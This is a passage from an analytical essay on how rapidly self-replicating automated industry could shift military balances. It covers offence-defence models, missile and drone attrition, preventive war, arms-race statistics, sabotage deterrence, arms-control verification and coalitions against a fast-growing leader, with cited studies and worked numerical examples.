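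Terrain and preparation mattered greatly on Iwo Jima too. According to Stymfal, eight months of air raids before the landing had hardened the defenders to bombardment. They fought from caves and concrete positions on ground rougher than the Americans had expected. Despite their superior forces and the long bombardment, the Americans still had to clear those positions on the ground.

Historical data can even suggest that extra attackers are a disadvantage. *Using the Fractal Attrition Equation to Construct a Metamodel* cites an analysis in which attackers' casualties are proportional to the ratio of attackers to defenders raised to the power 0.685. Attackers who outnumber defenders two to one would then suffer about 1.6 times the casualties of attackers who only match the defenders in number. But commanders send more troops where they expect harder fighting, so the strength of the defences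 may explain both the extra troops and the losses. Economists face the same problem when they try to detect a rival's effect on military budgets. The problem is a reason to distrust low estimates of the exponent as well as high ones.

### When both sides have more

Force ratios leave out the size of the battlefield. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens when attacker and defender both invest more. In their model of an invasion, the defender spreads its force evenly along a front because it doesn't know where the attack will come. The attacker concentrates on a few points, but only up to a limit, because units packed too closely obstruct each other and make easy targets. The attacker needs a local advantage to break through at any point.

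Garfinkel and Dafoe use ten points, a limit of one unit of force per point and a required advantage of two to one. Working through their formula for equal forces gives:

| Force on each side | Attacking force that breaks through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 or more | none |

With two units on each side, the defender has 0.2 at each point. The attacker puts one unit at each of two points, uses 0.4 to overcome the defence at each, and gets 0.6 through at both. With five units on each side, the defender has 0.5 at each point, and even the densest possible attack fails. Growth therefore helps the attacker while the front is thin, but helps the defender once it is full. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention a far more detailed 1991 model by Biddle and colleagues that led to the same conclusion.

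France in 1940 fits the pattern. The French fortified part of their eastern border with the Maginot Line but left out the Belgian part, apparently partly because of the cost, and the Germans went around the line. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that doubling both sides' resources would plausibly have helped the defence. They make a similar argument about the Normandy landings of 1944, where the Allies deceived the Germans into spreading out their forces, then suffered from congestion on one of their landing beaches.

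A large lead could be useless once the front is full. A follower with five units stops a leader with eighty just as it stops a leader with five, because the eighty cannot all fit. However, the model has only one round of fighting. If the leader could instead keep sending waves, and lost two units for each one it destroyed, it could wear the defence down by producing more than twice as much as the follower. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that more rounds would not usually change the basic pattern, but they have not explored this in depth.

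Forces also have to grow faster than the number of targets they protect, or the defence will not become any denser. An automated economy that grows a thousandfold may have a thousand times as many factories, mines and power stations to protect. In *The Adversarial Discount*, Bono (2026) found a similar problem in a contest model of cyberattacks. When defenders cannot use signs of an attack on one system to protect the others, the defence of each system shrinks towards zero as the number of systems grows. If they share that information fully, the number of systems no longer matters.

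### Interceptors and swarms

Missile defence is different because an interceptor that misses leaves a gap however many others there are. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a formula by Washburn and Kress. If the attacker fires A missiles, the defender fires D interceptors and each interceptor has a chance P of destroying its missile, then the expected number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

where Q is the chance that a surviving missile hits its target. Take P as 80 per cent and Q as 100 per cent:

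| Missiles | Interceptors per missile | Expected hits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 4 | about 2 |

If both sides expand a hundredfold, the number of hits also rises a hundredfold, and a ship that could survive 2 hits will not survive 200. To keep hits constant, the defender needs one more interceptor per missile each time the attack grows fivefold. After a thousandfold expansion, that is a little over five interceptors per missile instead of one. The defender must therefore expand faster than the attacker, but not impossibly fast. If interceptors cost more than missiles, the defender's burden is proportionally heavier.

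Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could put up a solid wall of interceptors, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. They think drones have a better chance of filling the air around a target, since drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn. Larger swarms would probably help attackers at first. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a later shift towards defence plausible but far from certain.

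### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the largest test so far of cheap, mass-produced drones. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites a forecast that Ukraine would make more than 4.5 million of them in 2025, about twice as many as in 2024. That is roughly 12,000 a day, or 12 a day for each kilometre of a 1,000-kilometre front. Russia makes about as many, so total production has risen sharply without giving either side a large lead in numbers.

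Production on this scale has not brought either side a quick victory. The front moved far less in 2023 and 2024, as drones multiplied, than it had in 2022. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model would produce this result if drones had filled the gaps in the front. But mines, trenches and artillery also slow attackers, and both armies had more of them after 2022. The stalemate is therefore consistent with an advantage for the defence but does not establish one. A better test would compare ground gained and losses across parts of the front where the two sides had different numbers of drones.

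The same drones could also favour defence at the front and attack behind it. Units crossing open ground have to get past the drones the defender has in the air. Long-range drone strikes on targets such as power stations are closer to the missile formula, in which damage grows with the size of the attack. The front line can therefore barely move while the damage to both economies rises.

Human pilots limit how far drone numbers can grow. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity*, people still fly most of the drones remotely, and weapons that could find, rank and pursue several kinds of target on their own had not appeared by the end of 2025. If each drone flies once and a pilot flies ten a day, 4.5 million drones a year require about 1,200 pilots. If the number of drones doubled ten more times, the same army would need more than a million. Without greater autonomy, most of the extra drones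 would sit in storage, so the evidence from Ukraine may be a poor guide to much larger fleets that fly themselves.

Counts of attacks also don't show whether more weapons bring victory. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites figures showing that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. The increase shows how quickly a cheap weapon can spread, but not whether it won anyone territory. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that the effect of battlefield AI on the risk of great-power war depends partly on whether the new technology favours attack or defence.

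### Making weapons and using them

Diminishing returns can set in when a state uses weapons as well as when it makes them. Even if factories have everything they need, an extra weapon may add less to the chance of winning than the one before because the front is crowded, pilots are scarce or the enemy is already close to defeat. A state can have either problem without the other. Ukraine's drone makers could double their output while the army ran short of pilots, and an army could have plenty of uses for shells that its country's factories cannot make.

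If the returns from using more weapons diminish only gradually, they give a follower little protection against exponential production. Suppose B's forces have stopped growing, A's double every year, and m is 1 in the ratio form. A's chance of failure falls from 50 per cent to 33, 20, 11 and then 6. Each extra weapon reduces that chance by less than the one before, but A adds so many more each year that the chance eventually halves annually.

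A hard limit on use helps the follower much more. On the ten-point front, B needs five units to stop a single attack of any size, so it can stop growing at five if it can replace its losses. A shortage that limits production on both sides lacks this benefit and can make invasion easier. If a lack of chips held both states at three units each, either could break through the other's front, whereas neither could if both had five.

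## Deterrence, preventive war and arms control

A follower whose army cannot hold the front may still be safe if it can punish an attacker. It needs enough weapons that those surviving a first strike could do more damage than the attacker would accept, which can be far fewer than the attacker has. During the Cold War, France had a few hundred nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands, yet French governments believed they could deter a Soviet attack because conquering France would not be worth losing Moscow.

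*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes a 1990 joint statement in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave priority to "highly survivable systems", so that neither would have a reason to strike first.

### How few weapons are enough

Suppose a state has 1,000 warheads left after an attack and fires them all at the attacker, whose defence has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one. On average, ten get through. If the interceptions are independent, the chance that none gets through is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. The attacker would need a 99.99 per cent chance of stopping each warhead to have a nine-in-ten chance of stopping them all.

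Independence is essential to this result. If the defence works perfectly in 99 wars out of 100 and fails completely in the other, an average of ten warheads still get through, but the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of escaping unharmed. A state with a small arsenal therefore gains from using several types of missile, launched from different places, so that no single countermeasure stops them all.

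Mass production of interceptors could quickly improve a defender's odds against a missile attack. In the missile-defence formula that Garfinkel and Dafoe used, if each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of success, a defender facing 1,000 warheads must fire about 2.9 interceptors at each, or 2,860 in all, to stop 99 per cent of them. Doubling the number of interceptors cuts the share of warheads that get through from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and the expected number of hits from ten to 0.1. An automated industry could make the extra interceptors in one doubling time.

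The nuclear state can respond by building more warheads. For ten of them to get through, it needs:

| Interceptors | Warheads needed |
|---|---|
| 2,860 | 1,000 |
| 28,600 | 7,000 |
| 286,000 | 54,000 |

The arsenal has to grow almost as fast as the defence, even though the defender must build four or five interceptors for each warhead. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud estimated that states had made about 125,000 nuclear explosives since 1945, and that China or India could build tens of thousands in about a decade with ordinary technology, which would be enough for the second row. But if the number of interceptors doubles every year, it grows tenfold in 3.3 years, so a state that waits to see them before enlarging its arsenal might act too late.

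Gubrud also expected sensors to become so small and numerous that missile submarines could no longer hide. Automated machinery could dig deep shelters for a whole population, and insect-sized devices could disable an enemy's weapons before a war began. The effects of such measures multiply. If an attacker destroys 90 per cent of 1,000 warheads on the ground and intercepts 99 per cent of the rest, only one gets through on average.

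In response, a nuclear state can hide its weapons better and design missiles to get past the defence. It can also set warheads to explode when an interceptor reaches them, which opens a gap in the defence. Patell and Guest (2026) stress in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a leading state would have to meet many demanding technical conditions before it could attack a nuclear power without unacceptable losses. A large lead in factories makes each condition easier to meet, but the leading state could not test the whole system before relying on it.

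### Fighting before the balance shifts

A state that expects to lose its deterrent, or to fall hopelessly behind, may prefer to fight while it still can. War harms both sides, so there should be a peaceful settlement that both prefer. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell showed that rivals may still fail to reach one because a rising state cannot guarantee that it will be generous once it is stronger. This commitment problem can cause war even when each side knows exactly how strong the other is.

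A simple two-period model gives the condition. States A and B dispute a region worth one unit this year and V units over all later years. If they fight, the winner keeps the region for good, and the war costs each side c. A's chance of winning is p₁ this year and p₂ next year, after B has grown. If there is no war, they divide the later value according to their chances of winning, so A gets p₂V. The most B can offer A for waiting is the whole of this year's unit. A therefore does better to fight now if

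p₁(1 + V) − c > 1 + p₂V

which is the same as

(p₁ − p₂)V > 1 − p₁ + c

The left side is the value A loses when power shifts. The right side is the most B can add to A's share this year, plus the cost of war.

In the following table, A and B start with equal forces, A's forces do not grow, and V is 10. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total forces.

| B's doubling time | A's chance of winning next year | Highest war cost at which A fights now |
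|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 48% | none |
| 3 years | 44% | 0.1 |
| 1 year | 33% | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 20% | 2.5 |
| 3 months | 6% | 3.9 |

If B doubles every ten years, A waits even if war costs nothing, because B can compensate A for the small loss from waiting. If B doubles every six months, A fights unless war would cost it more than the region yields in two and a half years. Shorter doubling times make war more likely because B's power grows much faster than anything B can hand over today.

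The motive for preventive war depends on the difference between the two states' growth rates. If both double at the same speed, p₂ equals p₁ and A has no reason to hurry, however fast both arsenals grow. If B doubles every 12 months and A every 15, A's chance of winning falls by only 3.5 percentage points in a year, and B can still make concessions large enough to prevent an attack.

Nuclear weapons affect the condition through c. In this example, A can never gain more than 4.5 units by fighting now, so A would wait if B could retaliate with nuclear weapons and destroy far more than that. Deterrence therefore protects a rising state as well as a declining one. But if A believes its survival is at stake, V also becomes enormous, and the condition no longer clearly predicts whether A would attack.

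*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) considers this choice for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. One reason it gives for doubting that states would start a preventive war is that policymakers with no experience of such a technology are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. But it also argues that states might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, to stop a rival gaining a decisive advantage. A robot industry would be harder to dismiss than superintelligence, because satellite images could show the factories multiplying.

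States have responded to a rival's growing power with both restraint and attack. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), but did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Germany in 1914 is the standard example of a state that fought because it feared falling behind a rival, in this case Russia, though Military Strategy Magazine noted around the centenary that historians were still revising their account of that year.

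In the model in Bonfatti and O'Rourke's *Growth, Import Dependence and War* (2014), dependence on strategic imports can lead a state that is catching up with the leader to attack first. They point out that most theories predict an attack by the leader, but that Japan was the follower when it attacked the West in 1941. A state whose robot industry relied on imported chips could be in a similar position.

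### Hidden investment

The two-period model takes B's growth as given, but a government chooses how much to invest in arms. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) show that this choice can prevent war. If everyone can see the investment, the rival's threat of preventive war deters it, and peace prevails. If the investment is hidden, a state may be tempted to arm and reveal its new strength once it is too late to stop. Knowing this, its rival may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 on such a suspicion, and the suspected weapons programmes turned out not to exist.

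Automated factories make the peaceful outcome harder to achieve, even if they are in plain view. A state can deter a rival's investment with a threat only if it can tell that the investment is military. A plant that makes tractors but can switch to missiles is part of the civilian economy until it switches, and few governments would give up economic growth because a rival called it a threat.

*Hedging for Better Bets* offers a more hopeful model, in which the declining state does not know whether the rising state is hostile. If the declining state adopts limited containment, such as stronger defences, a hostile rising state gains less by pretending to cooperate. Cooperation then becomes better evidence of good intentions and can prevent war even when the shift in power is large. In this model, preventive war is rational only when the declining state knows that the rising state's goals are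 incompatible with its own. But states need time to send and interpret such signals, and a doubling time of a few months would leave them little time to do so.

### Larger arsenals and safer ones

A runaway race could make war less likely. Intriligator and Brito argued in the 1980s that larger missile forces can stabilise deterrence, because more weapons survive a first strike. In the earlier example each missile can destroy 0.6 of an enemy missile, and a state needs two survivors to deter an attack. The results for different arsenals are:

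| Weaker side's missiles | Survivors if the attacker has the same number | Attacker's lead that would remove the deterrent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | more than 1.0 to 1 |
| 10 | 4 | more than 1.3 to 1 |
| 100 | 40 | more than 1.63 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 400 | more than 1.66 to 1 |

With fewer than five missiles each, neither side can deter the other, so two hostile states that disarm could pass through a dangerous stage before reaching zero. Above five missiles each, small leads become harmless as the arsenals grow. But a follower is never safe against a lead of more than 1.67 to one, however large the arsenals are. If arsenals double every year, a follower about nine months behind faces a lead of that size.

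In *Arming and Arms Races*, Fearon (2011) models two governments that choose in each period whether to build one more unit of arms and whether to attack. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many arms as the defender. If both states are alike and the build-up is worth its cost, they arm until neither could win by adding one more unit before the other responded. For m = 1.5, they stop at 3 units each, because 4 units against 3 is a ratio of only 1.33. For m = 1.1, they stop at 11 each. If reaching the safe level would cost too much, they fight at the outset.

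The safe level exists because one extra unit matters less as arsenals grow. If arsenals reproduce, a state that expands unnoticed gains the same ratio at any size. Suppose it can grow for d years before its rival responds, with a doubling time of T. No arsenal is then large enough to be safe unless

2^(d/T) < m

With m = 1.5 and a six-month delay, stability requires a doubling time longer than about ten months. If the doubling time is shorter, only faster detection or a stronger defence can restore it.

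Fearon also considers states that build at different speeds. If the faster state is not strong enough to attack at once, both may always build at first, and later each chooses unpredictably between building and stopping. War follows if the faster state builds when the slower one does not, so the danger comes some way into the race.

*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) argues that states are worst off when attackers have an intermediate advantage, because they then need large arsenals to deter attack. Small arsenals are enough when defence is much stronger. When offence is much stronger, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper. If offence starts out much stronger, a technology that gradually strengthens defence could therefore make states worse off before it makes them better off.

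### Fleets within reach of each other

Gubrud reached the opposite conclusion to Intriligator and Brito for forces that share a space. In the oceans and in orbit, the machines of rival states could mingle with no border between them. An attacker could send its machines a coded order in advance to strike their nearest opponents at the same moment. The victim's machines could shoot back automatically, but a warning from one part of the fleet would reach the others too late.

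Growth makes this worse because it brings enemies closer together. If both fleets grow a thousandfold in the same volume of sea, the average distance to the nearest opponent falls to a tenth of what it was, and a weapon crosses it in a tenth of the time. Radio travels only a short way through seawater, and sound takes about 11 minutes to cover 1,000 kilometres.

A first salvo can give the attacker an advantage even if it destroys only part of the other side's force. Suppose each side has 100 machines and the attacker destroys 30 before the other side can respond. The attacker then wins the rest of the battle with about 71 machines left under Lanchester's square law, or 30 under the linear law. Either outcome is much better than being attacked first, so both sides have reason to fire first if they think war is near.

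The disagreement with Intriligator and Brito depends on how many enemy weapons each weapon can destroy in a first strike. If the number is well below one, as it may be for missiles in hardened silos on opposite sides of an ocean, larger arsenals strengthen deterrence. If it is above one, growth adds targets faster than it adds surviving weapons. Gubrud thought that large nuclear arsenals at home ought to discourage an attack on mingled fleets, but doubted that commanders would stay calm enough for this deterrent to be reliable. Commanders might also expect a war at sea or in space to stay there. Keeping forces apart could therefore do more for stability than limiting their numbers.

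### How often arms races have ended in war

Political scientists have tested the link between arms races and war since the 1970s. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, studied 99 serious disputes between major powers. He estimated how fast each side's arms spending was rising before a dispute and multiplied the two rates to get an index that was high only if both were arming rapidly. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with only 3 of the other 71.

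Wallace had split the world wars into many pairs of states, so he counted a few great wars many times. Diehl (1983) revised the coding and the index for disputes between 1816 and 1970 and found a weaker contrast. One in four disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, compared with about one in eight of the rest, and no such build-up preceded almost 77 per cent of the wars. The sample included only about a dozen wars, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

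Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tested different combinations of arms race measures and dispute lists, and in every one found a significant link between arms races and escalation to war. In one test, 14 of 53 disputes that followed an arms race became wars (26 per cent), compared with 17 of 204 that did not follow one (8 per cent). Excluding the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference. Many of the arms races that Wallace and Diehl had counted as peaceful were between states that were at war with each other within five years.

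All these studies started from disputes, so they left out any arms race that had prevented a dispute from arising. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) corrected this by identifying arms races among strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. It found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, with no sign that they deterred either.

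This is fairly strong evidence that an arms race is a warning sign, but weaker evidence that arms races cause war, because states that expect to fight each other will arm first. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, called for tests of whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. Gibler and colleagues tried to account for existing hostility with a statistical model of how disputes arise, and still found the link. Most wars have other origins. Richardson noted that historians mentioned an arms race for only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929.

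*The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (Sample, 2002) extended the analysis to smaller states and found that mutual build-ups raised the risk of escalation between two major powers or two minor ones, but not between a major and a minor power. The link disappeared for major powers after the Second World War. Nuclear deterrence may explain this, but major powers have fought each other too rarely since 1945 for researchers to separate its effect from those of alliances, trade or luck.

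Richardson thought the dangerous arms races were those in which the yearly increase was itself growing. Later researchers mostly measured the speed of races and ignored acceleration. If arsenals double at a steady rate, each year's increase is larger than the last, so every such race would belong to the group Richardson considered dangerous, which nobody has properly tested.

### Deterrence by sabotage

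*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a form of deterrence that works before a rival has gained an advantage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. Since each state expects this response, each should be deterred from trying. The paper argues that AI projects are easy enough to sabotage that the major powers are already in this position.

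This kind of threat is harder to use than the threat of nuclear retaliation. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a rival would have to judge when an AI project, or an expanding robot industry, was about to become dangerous. It could act too late to stop it, or so early that it attacks a country that may have meant no harm. Katzke and Futerman warn that states may be more willing to attack if they think cyberattacks or conventional weapons will keep the war limited, but the victim may not agree that it is limited.

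Sabotage also buys less time when growth is fast. If a saboteur destroys a share s of a rival's factories, and the rest keep multiplying, the delay is

T × log₂(1/(1 − s))

Sabotage that destroys half of a rival's factories sets it back by one doubling time, and destroying 90 per cent sets it back by 3.3 doubling times. The larger setback lasts 33 years if factories double every ten years, 3.3 years if they double every year and about three months if they double every month. To hold a fast-growing rival at a constant size, the saboteur would have to destroy half its industry in every doubling time, which is hard to distinguish from war. Sabotage would work much better against a single vital supplier, such as the only plant that makes a certain chip.

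Patell and Guest think that states should consider reassurance before relying on threats. They examine how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another nation's survival. Public promises face two difficulties. A penalty for breaking them that is large enough to matter today may look trivial to a state that has since become dominant, and intentions change when new leaders take over or power tempts the current ones. They therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it very difficult or impossible for a state to exploit its lead.

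Partial reassurance may be enough to prevent a war, because rivals are unsure of the danger. Suppose a rival sees a one-in-two chance that a decisive advantage is possible, the same chance that the leader will get it, and the same chance that the leader would abuse it. The combined risk is one in eight. If reassurance lowers the chance of abuse to one in five, the combined risk falls to one in twenty, which might be too small to justify a war.

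### Inspecting factories that can switch

Katzke and Futerman argue that inspection has worked where military activity was easy to distinguish from civilian activity and was not integrated into the rest of the economy. They think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. An automated factory system meets neither condition. The same production line could make delivery drones one month and attack drones the next, and inspectors who saw enough plants to rule this out would also see many trade secrets.

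Counting finished weapons is easier, and Gubrud thought that states could verify a promise not to produce them in huge numbers if they let treaty partners place monitoring equipment on their territory. But a limit on stocks weakens as industry grows. Suppose that a treaty allows each state 1,000 missiles, and that its civilian plants could make another 1,000 in 24 months if they switched. If the plants double every year, making the extra missiles would take 12 months after one year and six weeks after four. Yearly inspections that were adequate at first would then be too infrequent to detect the buildup before it was complete.

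A treaty could reduce the danger of secret production by allowing larger arsenals, since a hidden batch of missiles matters less when each side has more. It could also limit things that are slow to make and have few civilian uses, such as nuclear material and the explosives and propellants in conventional weapons. Requiring that factories take six months to retool from civilian to military production would give further warning, if inspectors could confirm that the military tools were absent.

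*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes building verification into AI chips. States could use these chips to assure each other that their AI work would not upset the balance of power, or at least would not undermine anyone's nuclear deterrent. The second assurance is weaker because it would let one state gain an economic lead as long as the others could still retaliate. The idea might extend to factories, since robots also run on chips, but a state that made its own chips could leave the verification out.

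Gubrud expected an arms control regime to be much easier to set up in peacetime than during a confrontation, although the public is least interested in arms control when war seems remote. He gave priority to banning destructive devices in orbit and the aiming of ground-based weapons at objects in space, because the mingling of opposing forces would be most dangerous there.

Governments have instead begun by trying to regulate autonomous weapons. In November 2026, after more than a decade of talks, a UN conference decided to start drafting international rules on them.

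Rules on autonomy could limit how many weapons a state can use, though not how many it builds. If a person had to approve each attack, the supply of trained people would again limit a state with a million drones. Such rules would also be hard to verify, because a software update could remove the human from the decision without visibly changing the drone.

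## Coalitions, trade and the spread of technology

A follower that cannot match the leader alone may be able to do so with partners. How many it needs depends on how far one economy can pull ahead of all the others. In a Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Tom Davidson argues that the leader in AI might come to dominate without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He calls the essay speculative and leaves out the possibility that other states would use force to stop the leader.

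### How a country could pass 99 per cent of world output

A lead in output widens when growth accelerates. Davidson expects growth to accelerate once AI and robots can do both mental and manual work, because output could then pay for more labour, which would produce more output. His essay acknowledges that most economists do not expect a large acceleration.

Suppose one economy is 50 per cent larger than another. At today's growth rate of about 3 per cent a year, the larger economy is 14 years ahead, and it keeps that lead if both follow the same accelerating path. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the larger economy is 128 times the size of the smaller and produces more than 99 per cent of their combined output.

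Trade changes the result because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the rest could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country can therefore outgrow all the others only if it first produces more than half of world output.

Forethought suggests two ways a country could come to produce more than half of world output. The first is a large early lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 to 8 per cent between 1500 and 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would have about 73 per cent of the world total. The same rise would give China two-thirds. Britain is a weak precedent, since its rise took four centuries and still left it far below half.

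The second way is to form an alliance. By Davidson's figures, the United States has 25 per cent of world output, the European Union 15, Japan 4, Britain 3, Canada 2 and Australia 1.5, for a total of 50.5 per cent. If any one of them left, the bloc's share would fall below half.

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world, since a company can coordinate its decisions more easily than a country. Suppose it owned $1 trillion of physical capital and had nine months before rivals matched its AI. To overtake the $400 trillion that everyone else owns, its capital would have to double about once a month. Davidson thinks this is possible but unlikely. If its capital doubled once a year, catching up would take almost nine years, even if nobody else's capital grew.

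### Leaving the world market

No country makes everything it needs. A leader that stopped trading would have to recreate whole industries, including the one that makes the machines for printing advanced chips. In Forethought's example, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third, so a leader with more than half of world output keeps that majority.

The example depends on equal losses. The leader would probably lose more than the others, because they could still supply one another. If the leader starts with 60 units of output and the others with 40, and the leader loses two-thirds while the others lose half, both sides end with 20.

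A fast-growing economy would recover from the loss sooner. An economy that falls to a third of its size needs 1.6 doublings to recover, which takes 16 years if it doubles every ten years, 19 months if it doubles every year and 11 days if it doubles every week. Davidson thinks a gradual separation is more plausible than a sudden one, because the leader's output would grow more slowly during a gradual separation but never fall. A leader that could withstand separation might also negotiate terms of trade that preserved its advantage.

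### Copying the leader

Davidson finds the spread of technology a more convincing objection, since copying helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for much of the past century. According to Forethought, OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 alone made similar systems much easier to build. An AI's customers can also train their own systems on its answers, and a government could hardly stop a rival from obtaining a robot and taking it apart.

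Firms in the leading country would have strong reasons to support this process. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, and advanced AI would be most valuable when combined with them. If several American companies competed to sell AI services to German manufacturers, the manufacturers might keep most of the profit. German plants would build the new robots, which would then build the next generation in Germany.

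Each such sale makes the seller's country richer, but the buyer's country also learns something from it that the price does not reflect. A government trying to outgrow the world would therefore have to ban sales that benefit its own economy. Davidson can imagine this happening if a small group seized power with the help of obedient AI, or if the United States and its allies set out to leave authoritarian countries behind. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only if it made a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading, which it might never do.

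Copying may erode a leader's advantage less than this suggests, because people dismantle machines and retool factories at human speed. If AI made the leader's progress a hundred times faster, engineers elsewhere would still need about as long as before to copy a product, and it would be obsolete by the time they finished. Spies would also learn less once AI systems had replaced most of the people who know the secrets.

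This reply assumes that followers lack comparable AI. If they have it, they can copy faster too, with the advantage of a finished product to study. The following table shows the leader's advantage in output if a follower copies everything after a fixed delay:

| Leader's doubling time | Time needed to copy | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2 years | 1.15 to 1 |
| 1 year | 2 years | 4 to 1 |
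| 3 months | 2 years | 256 to 1 |
| 1 year | 2.4 months | 1.15 to 1 |

If AI speeds up copying as much as it speeds up growth, the leader's advantage does not change. Much therefore depends on whether the leader's AI is still far ahead when its factories start to multiply. If software progress slows down first, followers can obtain similar AI before most of the industrial growth happens. If software and factories start growing rapidly at the same time, even a follower six months behind in AI might catch up too late.

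### Who would be excluded next

A bloc that outgrows everyone else also sets a precedent. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of world output. A group of 51 could trade only among themselves and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first group.

But foresight may not prevent the first exclusion. Suppose everyone has an equal share and mainly wants to avoid being left out. Two people are safe from each other, because neither has more than half. Three are not safe, since two can exclude the third. Four are safe, because excluding one would leave an unsafe group of three. By the same reasoning, the safe sizes up to 100 are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, so 64 people in a group of 100 could exclude the other 36 and then stay together.

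Real countries are unequal and can't calculate this precisely. Davidson thinks the more important reasons a bloc might hold together are a shared ideology and, if the bloc is one country, a government that can stop part of the economy from breaking away.

### Three states with 40, 35 and 25 per cent

In this original example, state A has 40 per cent of world output, B has 35 and C has 25, and each has armed forces in proportion to its output. Neither B nor C alone can match A, but together they have 1.5 times A's forces. If A's forces go through log₂ 1.5 (about 0.58) more doublings than theirs, A matches the two combined.

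Matching the coalition's forces may not be enough for A to win. If defence is strong and A needs 1.5 times the coalition's forces, it has to gain 1.17 doublings. But if B and C fail to combine their forces and A can fight them one after the other, their forces are worth √(35² + 25²), or 43 units, under Lanchester's square law, and A needs to gain only 0.10 doublings.

| What A needs in order to prevail | Gain in doublings | If A doubles yearly and the others stand still | If A doubles monthly and the others stand still |
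|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times their combined forces | 1.17 | 14 months | 5 weeks |
| Equality with their combined forces | 0.58 | 7 months | 18 days |
| A slight advantage over them, one at a time | 0.10 | 5 weeks | 3 days |

If all three states double at the same speed, B and C lose nothing by waiting. If A doubles every 12 months and B and C double every 15, A takes almost three years to catch up. If B and C double every 24 months, A catches up in 14 months.

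A coalition also needs technology to spread among its own members. Suppose A and B double every year, but C doubles only every ten years. A matches B and C combined after 2.6 years, because the gap between A and B grows faster than C does. B could prevent this by giving its machines to C, though C might later use them against B.

When growth accelerates, B and C have to open their markets to each other before A becomes too large. Under the simple hyperbolic equation, A pulls away from both if all three grow separately. If A's first doubling takes a year, it passes their combined output after about 17 months, when it has grown 3.4-fold. After that, B and C could no longer outgrow A by forming a bloc, because the bloc would be smaller than A.

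### Who would join whom

B and C might not unite, since A could form a majority with either of them. In their formal theory of such situations, Ordeshook, Niou and Rose define two kinds of stability. A system has the first kind if no state risks losing its sovereignty. It has the second, "resource stability", if the distribution of wealth and power changes only because some economies perform better than others. *System stability and the balance of power* (1989) concludes that both kinds are possible.

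A simplified version shows how they differ. Suppose that A, B and C hold 40, 35 and 25 units of the world's resources, and that any group with more than half the total can take everything from the rest. A and B could attack C and divide its units so that each ended with 50, after which neither could take anything from the other. C can avoid this by giving A 10 units in advance, which leaves A with as much as the war would.

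A then has 50 units, B has 35 and C has 15, so neither A nor the other two together have more than half. B will not help A against C, because any further gain would let A overpower B. C survives, so the system is stable in the first sense, but C had to lose some of its resources before the distribution could settle.

Growth makes this settlement dangerous. If A's self-replicating factories multiply even slightly faster than the others', its share passes half at once, so a concession that keeps the peace this year could give A control of everything the next. C would do better to join B while the two still have a majority.

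### Letting an ally pay

Even allies who agree on the threat may disagree about who should pay. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) describes balancing as a collective good. Once a coalition stops a would-be hegemon, every state the hegemon threatened benefits, including those that contributed nothing. The economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser used this idea in 1966 to explain why the largest members of an alliance tend to bear a disproportionate share of its costs.

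The three-state example shows how serious this could be. Suppose an extra unit of arms costs 1, and its value to a state is the state's income divided by the total number of units that protect it. B has an income of 35, so it buys arms until it has 35 units, when another would be worth only the 1 it costs. These units also protect C, which has an income of 25. Another unit would be worth only 25/35, or 0.71, to C, so C buys none.

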